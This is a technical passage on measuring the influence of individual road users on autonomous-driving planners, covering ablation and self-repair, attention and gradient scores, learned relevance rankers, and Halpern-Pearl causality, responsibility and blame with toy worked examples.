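Comparing a part's direct and total effects shows how much later parts compensate when it is ablated. The direct effect is what the part adds to the final answer without passing through any later part. The total effect is how much the answer changes when the part is ablated and everything after it responds. If a part directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word, but ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2, later parts have made up the other 0.3.

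In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 32-layer model with seven billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23, where the pattern was clearest, the size of the loss accounted for 92% of the variation in the compensation. Some of the recovery came from another attention layer that increased its contribution, and the rest came from layers that normally suppress the leading answer but now suppressed it less. Earlier researchers had suspected that this kind of compensation came from dropout, a training method that switches off parts of a network at random, but this model was trained without it.

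*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair for single attention heads, which are much smaller parts, on ordinary text in several model families. The repair was partial and erratic. The same head could lose most of its effect on one word and none on the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

Some of the repair needed no active response. Before producing an answer, these models divide their final vector by a measure of its length. Suppose the vector is (6, 8), with length 10, and the answer depends on the first number, so the score is 0.6. Two heads contribute 3 each to that number. Removing one leaves (3, 8), with length 8.54 and a score of 0.35. The score falls by 0.25 instead of 0.3 because the divisor is also smaller. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect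 on the words where the head matters most, though they consider the figure rough. They also warn that some self-repair may be an artefact of the ablation, especially when the head's output is replaced with zeros.

Redundancy can make the results of single removals badly misleading. Gong and colleagues describe a well-studied case in GPT-2-small, in which three heads help the model pick the right name in a sentence. Removing all three lowers the right name's lead over the wrong one, initially 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Removing all eleven heads at once does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals added together. Conditional removal ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model.

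Researchers disagree about whether other parts of a model take over when one is ablated. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts are counterweights, which were already opposing the ablated part. Suppose a counterweight contributes 0.2 − 0.7λ, where λ is the strength of the signal it opposes. It contributes −0.5 when the signal is at full strength and 0.2 when the signal is absent. Ablation therefore moves it from opposing the answer to supporting it, although its rule hasn't changed. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in steps in four language models judging whether statements were true, and found that 68 of 81 later components responded linearly. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, but the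 tasks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison. The linear responses are good evidence against a backup that switches on at a threshold, at least within the range of signals the models normally produce.

All of these experiments ablate something inside the network, whereas removing a query changes the network's input. Garg and Beck (2026) come closer in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, where they delete, replace or misspell parts of the text given to language models. They also trained small models only on clean number sequences, and these models could often still continue a sequence with some of its numbers missing. Restoring the damaged positions had the greatest effect in the first layer. A few layers later the undamaged positions mattered more, which is consistent with the network filling the gap from the surrounding context. A planner might similarly fill in a missing lead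 car if the cars beside it are all slowing down.

None of these studies tests a driving planner, so we can't use their percentages to estimate how much SparseDrive or PlanT compensates. But attention itself causes some compensation. In the earlier example with two tokens, the first contributed 8.81 to the output. Masking it lowered the output by only 5.28, because the second token's weight rose from 0.12 to 1, which made up for 40% of the loss.

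How much this matters depends on what the experimenter wants to know. Influence is by definition a total effect. If the vehicle would still have braked without the car's query because other queries compensated for its absence, a low score correctly describes the effect of removing it. But the score is a poor guide to how much the planner was using that query when it was present.

An experimenter could separate the two in SparseDrive with one additional run per road user. The first run removes the road user's query and lets the rest of the planning part respond as usual. The second also removes the query, but holds the attention weights and the other road users' vectors at their original values throughout. If the plan moves much further in the second run, the planner has been compensating for the removal. However, freezing these values also puts the planner in an unfamiliar state, and the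 result needs the same checks against noise as any other removal.

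## Attention and learned scores as substitutes for ablation

Measuring influence takes at least one extra planner run per object, and there is rarely time for that in a moving vehicle. Autoware, an open-source driving system, needs about 160 milliseconds to plan one trajectory, as Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo report in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026). Removing 30 objects one at a time and replanning after each removal would take almost five seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 67 metres. Engineers therefore look for scores that take less computation. Scores based on attention weights take the least, because the planner already computes those weights.

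### Three ways to combine attention weights

PlanT 2.0 has eight layers with eight attention heads each. Each head is a separate attention calculation with its own learned comparisons, so in a single run each output vector assigns 64 weights to every object. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez tested three ways of turning these weights into one score. Last-layer attention averages only the eight weights from the final layer. Summed attention adds up all 64. Attention rollout, introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020), traces the weights back through the layers to the original inputs.

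Rollout is meant to deal with mixing. By the final layer, the vector that began as a cyclist may mostly hold information about the car next to it, so attention to "the cyclist" is partly attention to the car. For each layer, rollout averages the heads into a table W that lists how much each vector reads from every other. A layer adds what it reads to the vector's old content, so rollout averages W with the identity matrix I, which stands for each vector keeping what it had. It then multiplies the results for all L layers:

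A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I, rollout = A_L × … × A_2 × A_1

Take a planner with two layers, one head and three vectors:

| Who reads | From the plan | From the car | From the cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1: plan | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Layer 1: car | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 1: cyclist | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Layer 2: plan | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Last-layer attention gives the cyclist 0.6 and the car 0.2, while summed attention gives both 0.8. Rollout averages each layer's attention with the identity, so the plan's second-layer row becomes 0.6 for the plan, 0.1 for the car and 0.3 for the cyclist. After the first layer, the car makes up 0.3 of the plan's vector, all of its own and 0.4 of the cyclist's, so its rollout score is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.40. The cyclist scores 0.24, so rollout reverses the last-layer ranking even though the attention weights are the same.

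Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout on a six-layer language model that predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with a placeholder and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. These changes had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with final-layer attention and 0.71 with rollout. On a sentiment classifier, where they compared the scores with gradients instead, rollout did only slightly better than final-layer attention, with a correlation of 0.13 compared with 0.09.

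### Why a weight is not an effect

An attention weight describes how much of a vector the network reads, but not what the vector contains or what later layers do with it. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that each attention step transforms the vectors before adding them in proportion to their weights, so a vector's contribution also depends on its length after the transformation. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives an example in which a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2, twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. In BERT, a language model from 2018, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the markers separating passages received large weights but contributed little because their transformed vectors were short.

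Multiplying each weight by the vector's length corrects this, but the product still doesn't measure influence. In the earlier attention example, two tokens had weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If both have a value of 10, the output is 10, of which the first token contributes 8.8. Masking the first token gives the second all the weight, so the output stays at 10 and the first token's influence is 0.

A planner may also have to process an object's query to determine that the object doesn't matter. For example, only the query for the car ahead shows whether it is braking or pulling away. If the car is pulling away, its query can receive a lot of attention and leave the plan unchanged. Conversely, SparseDrive's collision check can reject a path because of a cyclist's predicted movement, an effect that never appears in the plan's attention weights.

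Gradients come closer to measuring an effect. They estimate how fast the plan changes as a query changes slightly, and multiplying this rate by the difference between the query and its replacement approximates the influence. One backward pass per output number gives the gradients for all the queries. The approximation fails at saturation, where the output no longer responds to small changes. A planner that has already stopped for a pedestrian five metres ahead won't react if the pedestrian moves ten centimetres, so the gradient is zero, although removing the pedestrian would set the vehicle moving. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) shows the same failure with f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2 but has a gradient of 0 at x = 2. The estimate can also be too high. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared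 gradient estimates in a language model with the effects of swapping internal values and found a weak fit (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice the true effects. *AtP* (2024) links many of the effects that gradients miss to saturated attention. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the usual fix, which is to average the gradient along a path from the replacement to the original input. This takes several runs and brings back the problem of choosing a replacement.

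### Attention compared with removal in 80,000 scenes

*PlanT* (2022), which introduced the predecessor of PlanT 2.0, claimed that attention weights identify the most relevant objects. In the test Lusvarghi and Gozalvez describe, a rule-based driver received only the object with the highest attention at each moment, and the researchers measured how well it avoided collisions. Gupta, Biswas and colleagues (2023), in *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving*, compared the same kind of score with human judgements of which road users matter. Both tests measure relevance, so a planner could do well on them by attending to exactly the objects a careful driver would watch, even if it based its plan on something else.

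Lusvarghi and Gozalvez tested influence directly by removing each object in PlanT 2.0's range, one at a time, in more than 80,000 scenes they generated on two CARLA maps. They called an object influential if removing it changed the planned speed or path by more than the noise floor from reordering the input list.

One rule for turning attention into a comparable yes-or-no answer ranks the objects by score and finds the first one whose score is more than β times the next one's. It flags that object and everything above it. With scores of 0.30, 0.28, 0.10 and 0.09, the ratios are 1.07, 2.8 and 1.11, so β = 2 flags the first two objects and β = 3 flags none.

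Last-layer attention did worst at every β, both in recall (the share of influential objects that the rule flags) and in precision (the share of flagged objects that are influential). Summed attention had the higher recall of the other two and rollout the higher precision. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez explain this by the arithmetic. Rollout multiplies, so it favours objects that receive attention in layer after layer, whereas a few strong heads are enough to give an object a high sum. The best results for summed attention were:

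| Measure | Straight, one lane | Straight, several lanes | Junction, one lane | Junction, several lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, one influential object | 98.3% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| Recall, two influential objects | none occurred | 48.6% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
| Precision, one object flagged | 27.9% | 25.1% | 52.0% | 50.9% |
| Precision, two objects flagged | 25.8% | 18.5% | 49.4% | 47.3% |

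The recall figures use β = 1.1 and the precision figures β = 2, so no single setting achieves both. The 98.3% is less impressive than it looks because the only influential object on a single-lane straight is normally the car directly ahead, and a rule that always flagged that car would do about as well. With two influential objects, recall falls to just under 50%, about what a method would score by finding one of the two each time. In one multi-lane example, slow cars blocked both lanes, and attention identified only the one in the ego vehicle's lane. At a junction, it identified the car in front, which was already leaving, but missed the car crossing the ego vehicle's path.

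Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that PlanT learned this habit from its teacher, PDM-Lite, which sets its speed by the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead. That is plausible, though they didn't train a version with a different teacher to test it.

Precision is harder to interpret because every flag is a false alarm in a scene where no object is influential, and such scenes are probably common on an open straight. The noise floor is also so high that a car whose removal raises the planned speed by 1.9 m/s, or nearly 7 km/h, counts as having no influence. Some of the false alarms may be objects with a real but moderate effect.

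They add up an object's attention scores over 22 output vectors, which may also put attention at a disadvantage, because 20 of the vectors determine the steering and only two the speed. On a single-lane straight, where the car ahead mostly affects speed, the two vectors that matter most make up a small share of the total. For removals, they treated speed and path separately and took the larger ratio, and they could have done the same for attention.

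### A study that favoured attention

Hazard, Bhagat and colleagues (2022) had reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Importance is in your attention*. They used LaneGCN, a forecaster that predicts the paths of all vehicles in a scene, including the ego vehicle. In 2,000 recorded scenes from the nuPlan dataset, they removed neighbours ranked highly by attention, one at a time, and measured how far the ego vehicle's predicted path moved. The correlation between a neighbour's attention score and this shift was 0.477 for the top-ranked neighbour, 0.341 for the second and 0.211 for the third.

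Hazard and colleagues call the correlation "highly positive", but 0.477 squared is 0.23, so the score accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the shift. (Their table gives 0.128 as the squared value and prints 0.228 one column further on. The numbers fit together if two columns have changed places, and in that case the correlation between attention and the change in forecast error is only 0.128.)

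The falling correlations don't show that the model gives the most attention to the most important neighbours, as the paper also suggests. Each correlation compares neighbours of the same rank across different scenes, so it can't show whether the first neighbour in a scene matters more than the second.

The two studies also measure different things. Hazard and colleagues score a neighbour by the length of the vector it adds to the ego vehicle's vector, not by its attention weight, which is close to what Kobayashi and colleagues recommend. LaneGCN has two layers of attention between vehicles, while PlanT 2.0 has eight layers in all, so information has less opportunity to mix in LaneGCN. And a moderate correlation across scenes is easier to achieve than flagging the right objects within each scene. Scoring PlanT's objects by vector length in the same 80,000 scenes would show how much the choice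 of score matters. Until then, the evidence against attention in driving planners applies to raw weights.

### When the reference is wrong

The comparison with PlanT uses single removal as the ground truth, although this method misses redundant objects. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez raise this objection themselves in their paper with Urbano Hidalgo. Their example is a vehicle waiting to turn left while two cars approach. Removing either car leaves the other in the way, so neither has any influence by this measure. They therefore measure each object's influence by adding it to an empty scene.

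If attention flagged both of those cars, they would count as two false alarms in the comparison with PlanT. Precision could therefore be better than the table suggests, particularly at junctions and in queues. The objection applies much less to recall. Every object that attention missed had moved the plan by more than the noise floor when it was removed, so redundancy can't have caused those misses. Running the add-one test on the same scenes would show how many of the false alarms were redundant objects.

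### Training a model to predict influence

Another way to avoid the extra runs is to do them in advance and train a small model on the results. Refaat and colleagues ran their planner on recorded drives and logged how much each road user's constraint changed the plan. They sorted road users into three classes by the size of the change and trained a ranker on about 54 million planning steps.

The ranker feeds ten top-down images of the surrounding 80 by 80 metres, which encode lanes, speeds, accelerations and times, into a convolutional network. A pair of decision trees then combines the network's output with hand-designed features, such as how soon a road user could reach the vehicle's path. Training compares two road users from the same moment and penalises the ranker if the less important one scores higher.

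On 11 million new planning steps, the ranker put a road user from the top class first 86.9% of the time. Ranking by who would cross the vehicle's path soonest did so 21.9% of the time. With hand-designed features alone, training on pairs raised the figure from 35.6% to 78.0%. The trees rank thousands of road users in about half a millisecond, while the convolutional network takes about 10 milliseconds and runs in parallel, one planning cycle behind.

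These figures measure how well the ranker reproduces its labels, but the labels themselves can misassign credit because the planner adjusts its path step by step until it satisfies every constraint. If two pedestrians both require a stop, the one it handles first could get credit for the whole change and the other could get none, as in a single ordering of a Shapley calculation.

Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, object that such labels depend on one planner's internal records. They instead score a pair of vehicles by how much knowing one's future path would change the forecast for the other. Forecasting the ego vehicle's path from only the highest-scoring vehicles worked better than using the closest ones, but only when they kept four or fewer. Two cars in parallel lanes were also scored as interacting when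 both were only slowing for the same traffic light. The labels' dependence on one planner is an advantage for measuring influence, because influence is a property of a particular planner.

Lusvarghi and colleagues trained their model on add-one results from Autoware in 10,000 simulated scenes at one T-junction. It predicts how far, on average, an object would shift the planned positions, with a typical error of 0.5 metres on values between 0 and 10.4 metres (R² = 0.79). It takes 0.9 milliseconds per object, so 30 objects take 27 milliseconds. But it was trained only on cars at that junction, and its inputs include each car's true path over the next ten seconds, which a simulator can supply but a real vehicle would have to predict. Every training example contains a single object, so the model can't learn joint effects, such as that of the parked van and the oncoming car in scene E.

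### Learning from reward instead of removals

Bosio, Woelki and colleagues (2025), in *RDAR*, do not use removal even as a source of labels, for three reasons. Removing a road user can change the plan without making it worse. Scoring every road user takes many runs. A comparison at one instant misses delayed consequences, such as a collision several seconds after the vehicle failed to account for someone.

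The scoring network learns by reinforcement. At each step it scores all road users and passes only k of them to a trained planner that stays fixed. The simulator then advances, and the scoring network receives a reward for good driving. If it leaves out a pedestrian who matters, the vehicle may later hit that pedestrian, which lowers the reward.

During training, the k road users are drawn at random, one after another, with probabilities that depend on their scores. If three road users have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the chance of drawing the first and then the second is 0.6 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.45. Because the draws are random, road users with high scores are sometimes hidden, and the network can learn from the effect. Bosio and colleagues also vary k between scenarios so that the network learns to rank all the road users, not just pick the top ten. On the road, the planner would receive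 the k road users with the highest scores.

They trained on about two million ten-second scenarios from real driving and tested on 12,000 others, with k = 10:

| Road users the planner receives | Scenarios with a collision | Comfort (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.68% | 0.61 |
| top ten by single removal | 0.75% | 0.58 |
| top ten by RDAR | 0.77% | 0.60 |
| ten closest | 1.34% | 0.59 |
| ten at random | 12.5% | 0.39 |

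RDAR and single removal differ by about two collisions in 12,000 scenarios, which is far too few to show which is better. The results therefore support only the second of the three arguments, that RDAR replaces all the extra planner runs with one run of its scoring network. If harmless changes or delayed consequences had seriously distorted the removal scores, the vehicle should have crashed more often when it relied on them. Redundancy doesn't seem to have caused many collisions either, perhaps because ten places leave room for a few road users with low scores.

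A reward-trained score is still a poor substitute for influence in an audit. In scene C, the toy planner slows from 15 to 12 m/s for a mailbox. Hiding the mailbox would let the vehicle drive faster at no risk, so a scoring network trained for safe progress would learn to rank it low. The planner's response to the mailbox is the shortcut the auditor is looking for, and single removal measures the mailbox's influence as 3 m/s.

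## Influence, actual causes and responsibility

The mailbox in scene C has an influence of 3 m/s, and the child in scene D has none. Both scores are correct, but neither shows whether the planner drove well, or who is at fault if the vehicle hits the child. Someone who asks what caused a manoeuvre may be asking any of five questions:

| Question | Mailbox in scene C | Child in scene D |
|---|---|---|
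| Did removing the query change the output? | yes, by 3 m/s | no |
| Was the object an actual cause of this plan? | yes | no |
| Could the object physically affect the drive? | no | yes |
| Should the planner have responded to it? | no | yes |
| Who or what is to blame for the result? | depends on facts outside the scene | depends on facts outside the scene |

The questions about removal and actual causes have the same answer here but different answers in scene B, where removing either pedestrian alone changes nothing, although the pedestrians are the reason for the stop. An object's physical effect can also differ from the proper response to it. The planner should stop for a red light even though the light won't collide with anything. A car following close behind could hit the ego vehicle, but normally the planner needn't do anything about it.

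### What ablation settles

Ablation is a causal experiment on the network. With the ego state and any random seed fixed, the plan depends only on the queries, and the experimenter changes one of them. Causality researchers call this an intervention, which means setting a variable to a chosen value regardless of what would normally determine it. They write it do(·), and Guo and colleagues use this notation for suppressing queries in a running planner.

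If only one query is edited between two runs of the planner, the edit must have caused any change in the plan, though part of the change may come from the replacement value, as with zeros. Recorded drives can't replace this experiment because they don't show whether drivers slowed for the mailboxes or for the streets where the mailboxes stood. Correlations in the training data may explain why the network learned to respond to mailboxes, but they don't confound the measurement of that response.

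The experiment changes the network's input, not the street. If the detector reports a car that isn't there, that car's query can still have a large influence. Conversely, the vehicle hidden by a building at the simulated junction has no query, even though the ego vehicle stops because of it.

To find out whether an object caused the plan, one needs both the planner and a model of how objects give rise to queries. Running the planner more often does not provide that model. It also does not determine whether an object is physically relevant, which depends on where things are and how they move; what the proper response is, which depends on a standard of good driving; or who is to blame, which depends on what people knew.

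### Actual causes

An actual cause is a cause in a particular case. "This man's smoking gave him lung cancer" is a claim about an actual cause, whereas "smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim. Under the but-for test, which lawyers often use, an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Single removal applies this test to the plan, and it fails in scene B for the usual reason that something else would have produced the same outcome.

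Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition in 2001 that handles such cases, and they revised it in 2005. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplified it. Every version starts from a causal model, which is a list of variables, each with an equation that gives its value from the others. Background conditions supply the starting values, which determine all the rest because the equations contain no loops. For the toy planner, the variables are the speed and whether each query is present.

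In the modified version, a set of events X is an actual cause of an outcome if it passes three tests:

1. The events in X and the outcome all happened.
2. Some other setting of the variables in X would have prevented the outcome, if necessary with certain other variables held at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of X passes the other two tests.

Each event in such a set is part of a cause. No smaller part of the set may also qualify, which excludes irrelevant events. For example, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then "dropping the cigarette and sneezing" isn't a cause of it.

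When X is a single event and nothing else needs to be held fixed, this is the but-for test. Halpern proves that a but-for cause is an actual cause under all three versions of the definition. An object whose removal changes the plan is therefore an actual cause of that plan, at least in a causal model of the network. But an actual cause need not be a but-for cause, so an object with an influence of 0 may still be an actual cause.

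In scene B, removing one pedestrian doesn't let the vehicle move, even when the other is held at its actual value, "present". Only removing both does, so the two pedestrians together are the cause of the stop, and each is part of that cause. In Halpern's own example, which has the same structure, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned the forest down. The older versions of the definition also allow other variables to be set to values they didn't have, such as "no match", so under them the lightning is a cause by itself. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in his new version.

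Holding variables fixed matters when one potential cause acts before another can. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first. A two-stage planner can behave the same way. Suppose the network proposes a speed of 0 if it receives a pedestrian's query and 15 m/s otherwise. A collision check then reduces any positive speed to 0 if a cyclist is in the way. When both the pedestrian and the cyclist are present, the network proposes 0, so the check changes nothing.

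Removing the pedestrian raises the proposal to 15 m/s, but the check then steps in because of the cyclist, so the vehicle still stops. Removing only the cyclist doesn't change the speed either, so both have an influence of 0. If the check is held at "did not step in", as in the original run, removing the pedestrian raises the speed to 15 m/s, so the pedestrian is an actual cause of the stop. The cyclist is not, because removing it leaves the network's proposal at 0 no matter what is held fixed. An engineer could run this test on a real planner by storing the check's result from the original run and reusing it in the edited run.

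### Degree of responsibility

A definition of actual cause gives a yes or a no. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, added a number. If an event is a cause of an outcome, its degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables whose values must change before the outcome depends on the event. If the event is not a cause, its degree of responsibility is 0. Chockler and Halpern use the 2001 definition, under which each pedestrian in scene B is a cause and not just part of one.

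Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If the candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner is already decisive (k = 0), so each of those six voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive (k = 5), so each voter has a degree of 1/6. The degrees add up to 6 in the first election and 11/6 in the second, so they aren't shares of the outcome. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that they don't behave like probabilities either.

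For the toy planner, with each query either present or absent, the results are:

| Scene and outcome | Query | Influence (m/s) | Other changes needed (k) | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: speed exactly 9 | slow car | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| A: speed exactly 9 | mailbox | 0 | not a cause | 0 |
| A: speed below 15 | slow car | 3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| A: speed below 15 | mailbox | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| B: vehicle stopped | each pedestrian | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
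| C: speed below 15 | mailbox | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| D: speed 15 | child | 0 | not a cause | 0 |
| E: vehicle stopped | parked van | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| E: vehicle stopped | oncoming car | 12 | 0 | 1 |

If we put the child from scene D into scene B, the child's degree of responsibility is 0 and each pedestrian's is still 1/2. Responsibility separates a query that has no effect from a redundant one, which single removal can't do. With ten pedestrians in the road, each has a degree of 1/10. The Shapley values for these scenes are in metres per second, whereas responsibility only counts changes. So for the outcome "the plan is exactly this one", a query that shifts the plan by a centimetre and a query that shifts it by ten metres can both have a degree of 1.

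Scene A shows why the outcome needs an exact description. Without the car, the speed would be 12 m/s, so the mailbox alone is enough to keep it below 15 m/s but not to keep it at exactly 9 m/s. In this sense, the mailbox is half responsible for the vehicle driving slowly (below 15 m/s), but not responsible for it driving at 9 m/s.

In a similar example from Halpern, one company dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a cause. If 80 are enough, only the larger polluter is a cause under the modified definition, and if 50 are enough, the two are a cause only together. A planner's output has no natural threshold like the lethal dose, so an auditor has to choose one, preferably before seeing which objects it implicates. For scene A, any limit above 12 and up to 15 m/s implicates the mailbox.

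The mailbox in scene C is fully responsible for the slowing even though it is physically irrelevant. The responsibility score describes how this planner arrived at 12 m/s, even if its reason for choosing that speed was bad.

In scene D, the planner would drive at 15 m/s with or without the child, so the child is not a cause of the speed. The planner lacks a rule that caps its speed for children. One can add this rule to the causal model as a variable with the actual value "absent". Changing the value to "present" stops the vehicle, so the rule's absence is a but-for cause of the speed, with a degree of 1. Removing queries cannot reveal this cause, because the missing rule is not one of the queries.

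The variables' possible values also need limits, because the second test in the definition requires only that *some* other setting prevent the outcome. If an experimenter may replace the child with one of scene B's pedestrians, the speed falls from 15 m/s to 0, and the child's query becomes a but-for cause of driving at 15 m/s. By that standard, almost any query causes almost any plan, since a hazardous enough replacement will nearly always change the plan. The table avoids this problem by allowing only presence and absence.

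Chockler and Halpern discuss a version in which only reasonable settings count. In the planner with two stages, holding the check at "did not step in" gives the pedestrian a degree of responsibility of 1, because nothing else has to change. But in that setting the check does not step in even though a cyclist is in the vehicle's way, which contradicts its own rule. If that setting is excluded, the cyclist must be absent before the pedestrian matters, and the degree falls to 1/2. Suzy's degree for the broken bottle falls from 1 to 1/2 in the same way.

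*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) cites evidence that Chockler and Halpern's measure agrees, at least qualitatively, with how people divide responsibility. But the measure counts changes in a model. Chockler and Halpern state that they deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the person who acted, and moral judgement seems to need both.

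### Blame

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, because someone can cause harm without having had any reason to expect it. Degree of blame belongs to an action and depends on what the agent knew beforehand:

blame = sum over the situations the agent considered possible of (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it)

In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets and the others hold blanks, and nobody knows which rifle is live. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks every rifle is equally likely to be the live one, each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

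Suppose a company releases the toy planner and a vehicle hits the child from scene D. The release is a but-for cause of the collision, so its degree of responsibility is 1. Before the release, the company believed there was a 2% chance that the planner did not respond to children, and otherwise expected it to stop for them. Considering only situations where a child runs into the road, the company's degree of blame is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. But if a routine test with a dummy would have revealed the missing response, the company's degree of blame is close to 1 relative to what it should have known.

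Chockler and Halpern make the same point about a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing of a well-documented side effect. Legal theories differ on whether to use what the person knew, should have known, or knew afterwards. The formula works with any of these but doesn't determine which is appropriate.

A mailbox can be responsible in Chockler and Halpern's sense, but it can't be to blame because it has no beliefs. The company, the engineers or a safety driver can be to blame. Assessing their blame requires test records and knowledge of who made which decision. The influence scores at the moment of the collision are at most a small part of that evidence.

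### Responsibility measured by masking images

Researchers have applied these definitions to image classifiers by painting over parts of the picture. DeepCover, an early tool, ranked pixels by statistical fault localisation, which programmers use to find faulty code by comparing test runs that pass with runs that fail. Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, built a tool that ranks pixels by degree of responsibility instead. Its successor is ReX, which according to *You Only Explain Once* (2023) was formerly called DeepCover.

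In the causal model, each pixel is a variable that is either visible or masked, and the outcome is whether the classifier still gives the original label. Chockler, Kroening and Sun call a pixel a cause if there is a set of other pixels such that masking any or all of them leaves the label unchanged, but masking the whole set and the pixel together changes it. If the smallest such set has k pixels, the pixel's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). They show that their definition of a cause agrees with the full definition of an actual cause as long as the inputs don't affect one another.

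*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) defends the assumption that changing one input doesn't change the others. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated because they show the same objects, but painting over one pixel doesn't alter the next. Likewise, deleting a car from PlanT 2.0's object list doesn't alter the other objects in the list. The assumption fails when an experimenter edits a camera image and treats the detected objects as the inputs, because painting over a van can alter the query that represents a cyclist.

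Exact calculation would mean testing every subset of the pixels, so ReX approximates it:

1. It cuts the image into four rectangles at random.
2. It masks the rectangles in every combination and runs the classifier on each result. This takes 14 runs, not counting the intact and the fully masked image.
3. It calculates each rectangle's responsibility, cuts the responsible ones into four again and repeats the test on the smaller parts. It stops when the parts contain fewer than ten pixels or all have the same responsibility.
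4. It spreads each part's responsibility evenly over its pixels. It then starts again with a new random cut, by default 20 times in all, and averages the results.
5. Beginning with a fully masked image, it restores pixels in order of responsibility until the classifier gives the original label again.

If the classifier needs two rectangles together, ReX keeps one visible while it subdivides the other. The restored pixels are its explanation of the label. In experiments by Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, these pixels made up 3% to 5% of the image on average. In a picture of a bus with a person standing in front of it, responsibility peaked on both sides of the person, and the area around the rear tyre was enough for the label "bus".

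ReX checks the final set of pixels on the classifier, so the set is always sufficient for the label, but it may not be the smallest such set. The ranking depends on where the random cuts fall, so ReX averages over many of them. ReX also assumes that the most responsible pixels lie inside the most responsible rectangles. An important pixel surrounded by unimportant ones could violate this assumption, though Chockler, Kelly and colleagues report no such case in practice.

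The measure itself changed between the two papers. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues define "sufficient responsibility" as 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains the pixel. An explanation is a minimal set of pixels that produces the label when everything else is masked. (Their pseudocode still prints 1/(k + 1), but their worked example follows the new definition.) The older measure depends on how much must change before removing an input matters. The newer one depends on how much other input it needs to produce the output. In the toy scenes, they give opposite results:

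| Scene and outcome | Degree of responsibility | Sufficient responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| B: each pedestrian, for the stop | 1/2 | 1 |
| E: van and oncoming car, for the stop | 1 each | 1/2 each |

Each pedestrian alone is enough to stop the vehicle, so each has a sufficient responsibility of 1. The van and the oncoming car stop it only together, so each has a sufficient responsibility of 1/2. Sufficient responsibility differs from responsibility based on actual causes much as adding one query to an empty scene differs from removing one from a full scene. A paper that reports "responsibility" therefore has to state which measure it used. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) defines sufficient causes separately from actual causes.

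ReX could work on a planner's queries instead of pixels if the experimenter first turns the plan into a yes-or-no outcome, such as "brakes to below 5 m/s". Chockler, Kelly and colleagues show that the number of runs grows in proportion to 2⁴ × inputs × repetitions. For 50 queries and 20 repetitions, that product is 16,000, while the number of subsets of 50 queries is about 10¹⁵. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, but neighbouring entries in a list of queries may be a bus and a mailbox, so it would make more sense to group queries by their position on the road.

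The problem with replacement values also applies to masking. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) acknowledges that almost every masked image ReX produces lies outside the classifier's training distribution. According to *3D ReX* (2025), which extends the tool to brain scans, the right masking value is open to debate and often depends on the dataset, task and model. Under the formal definition, the pixels beneath grey rectangles count as causes even if the classifier changes its label because it handles such rectangles badly.

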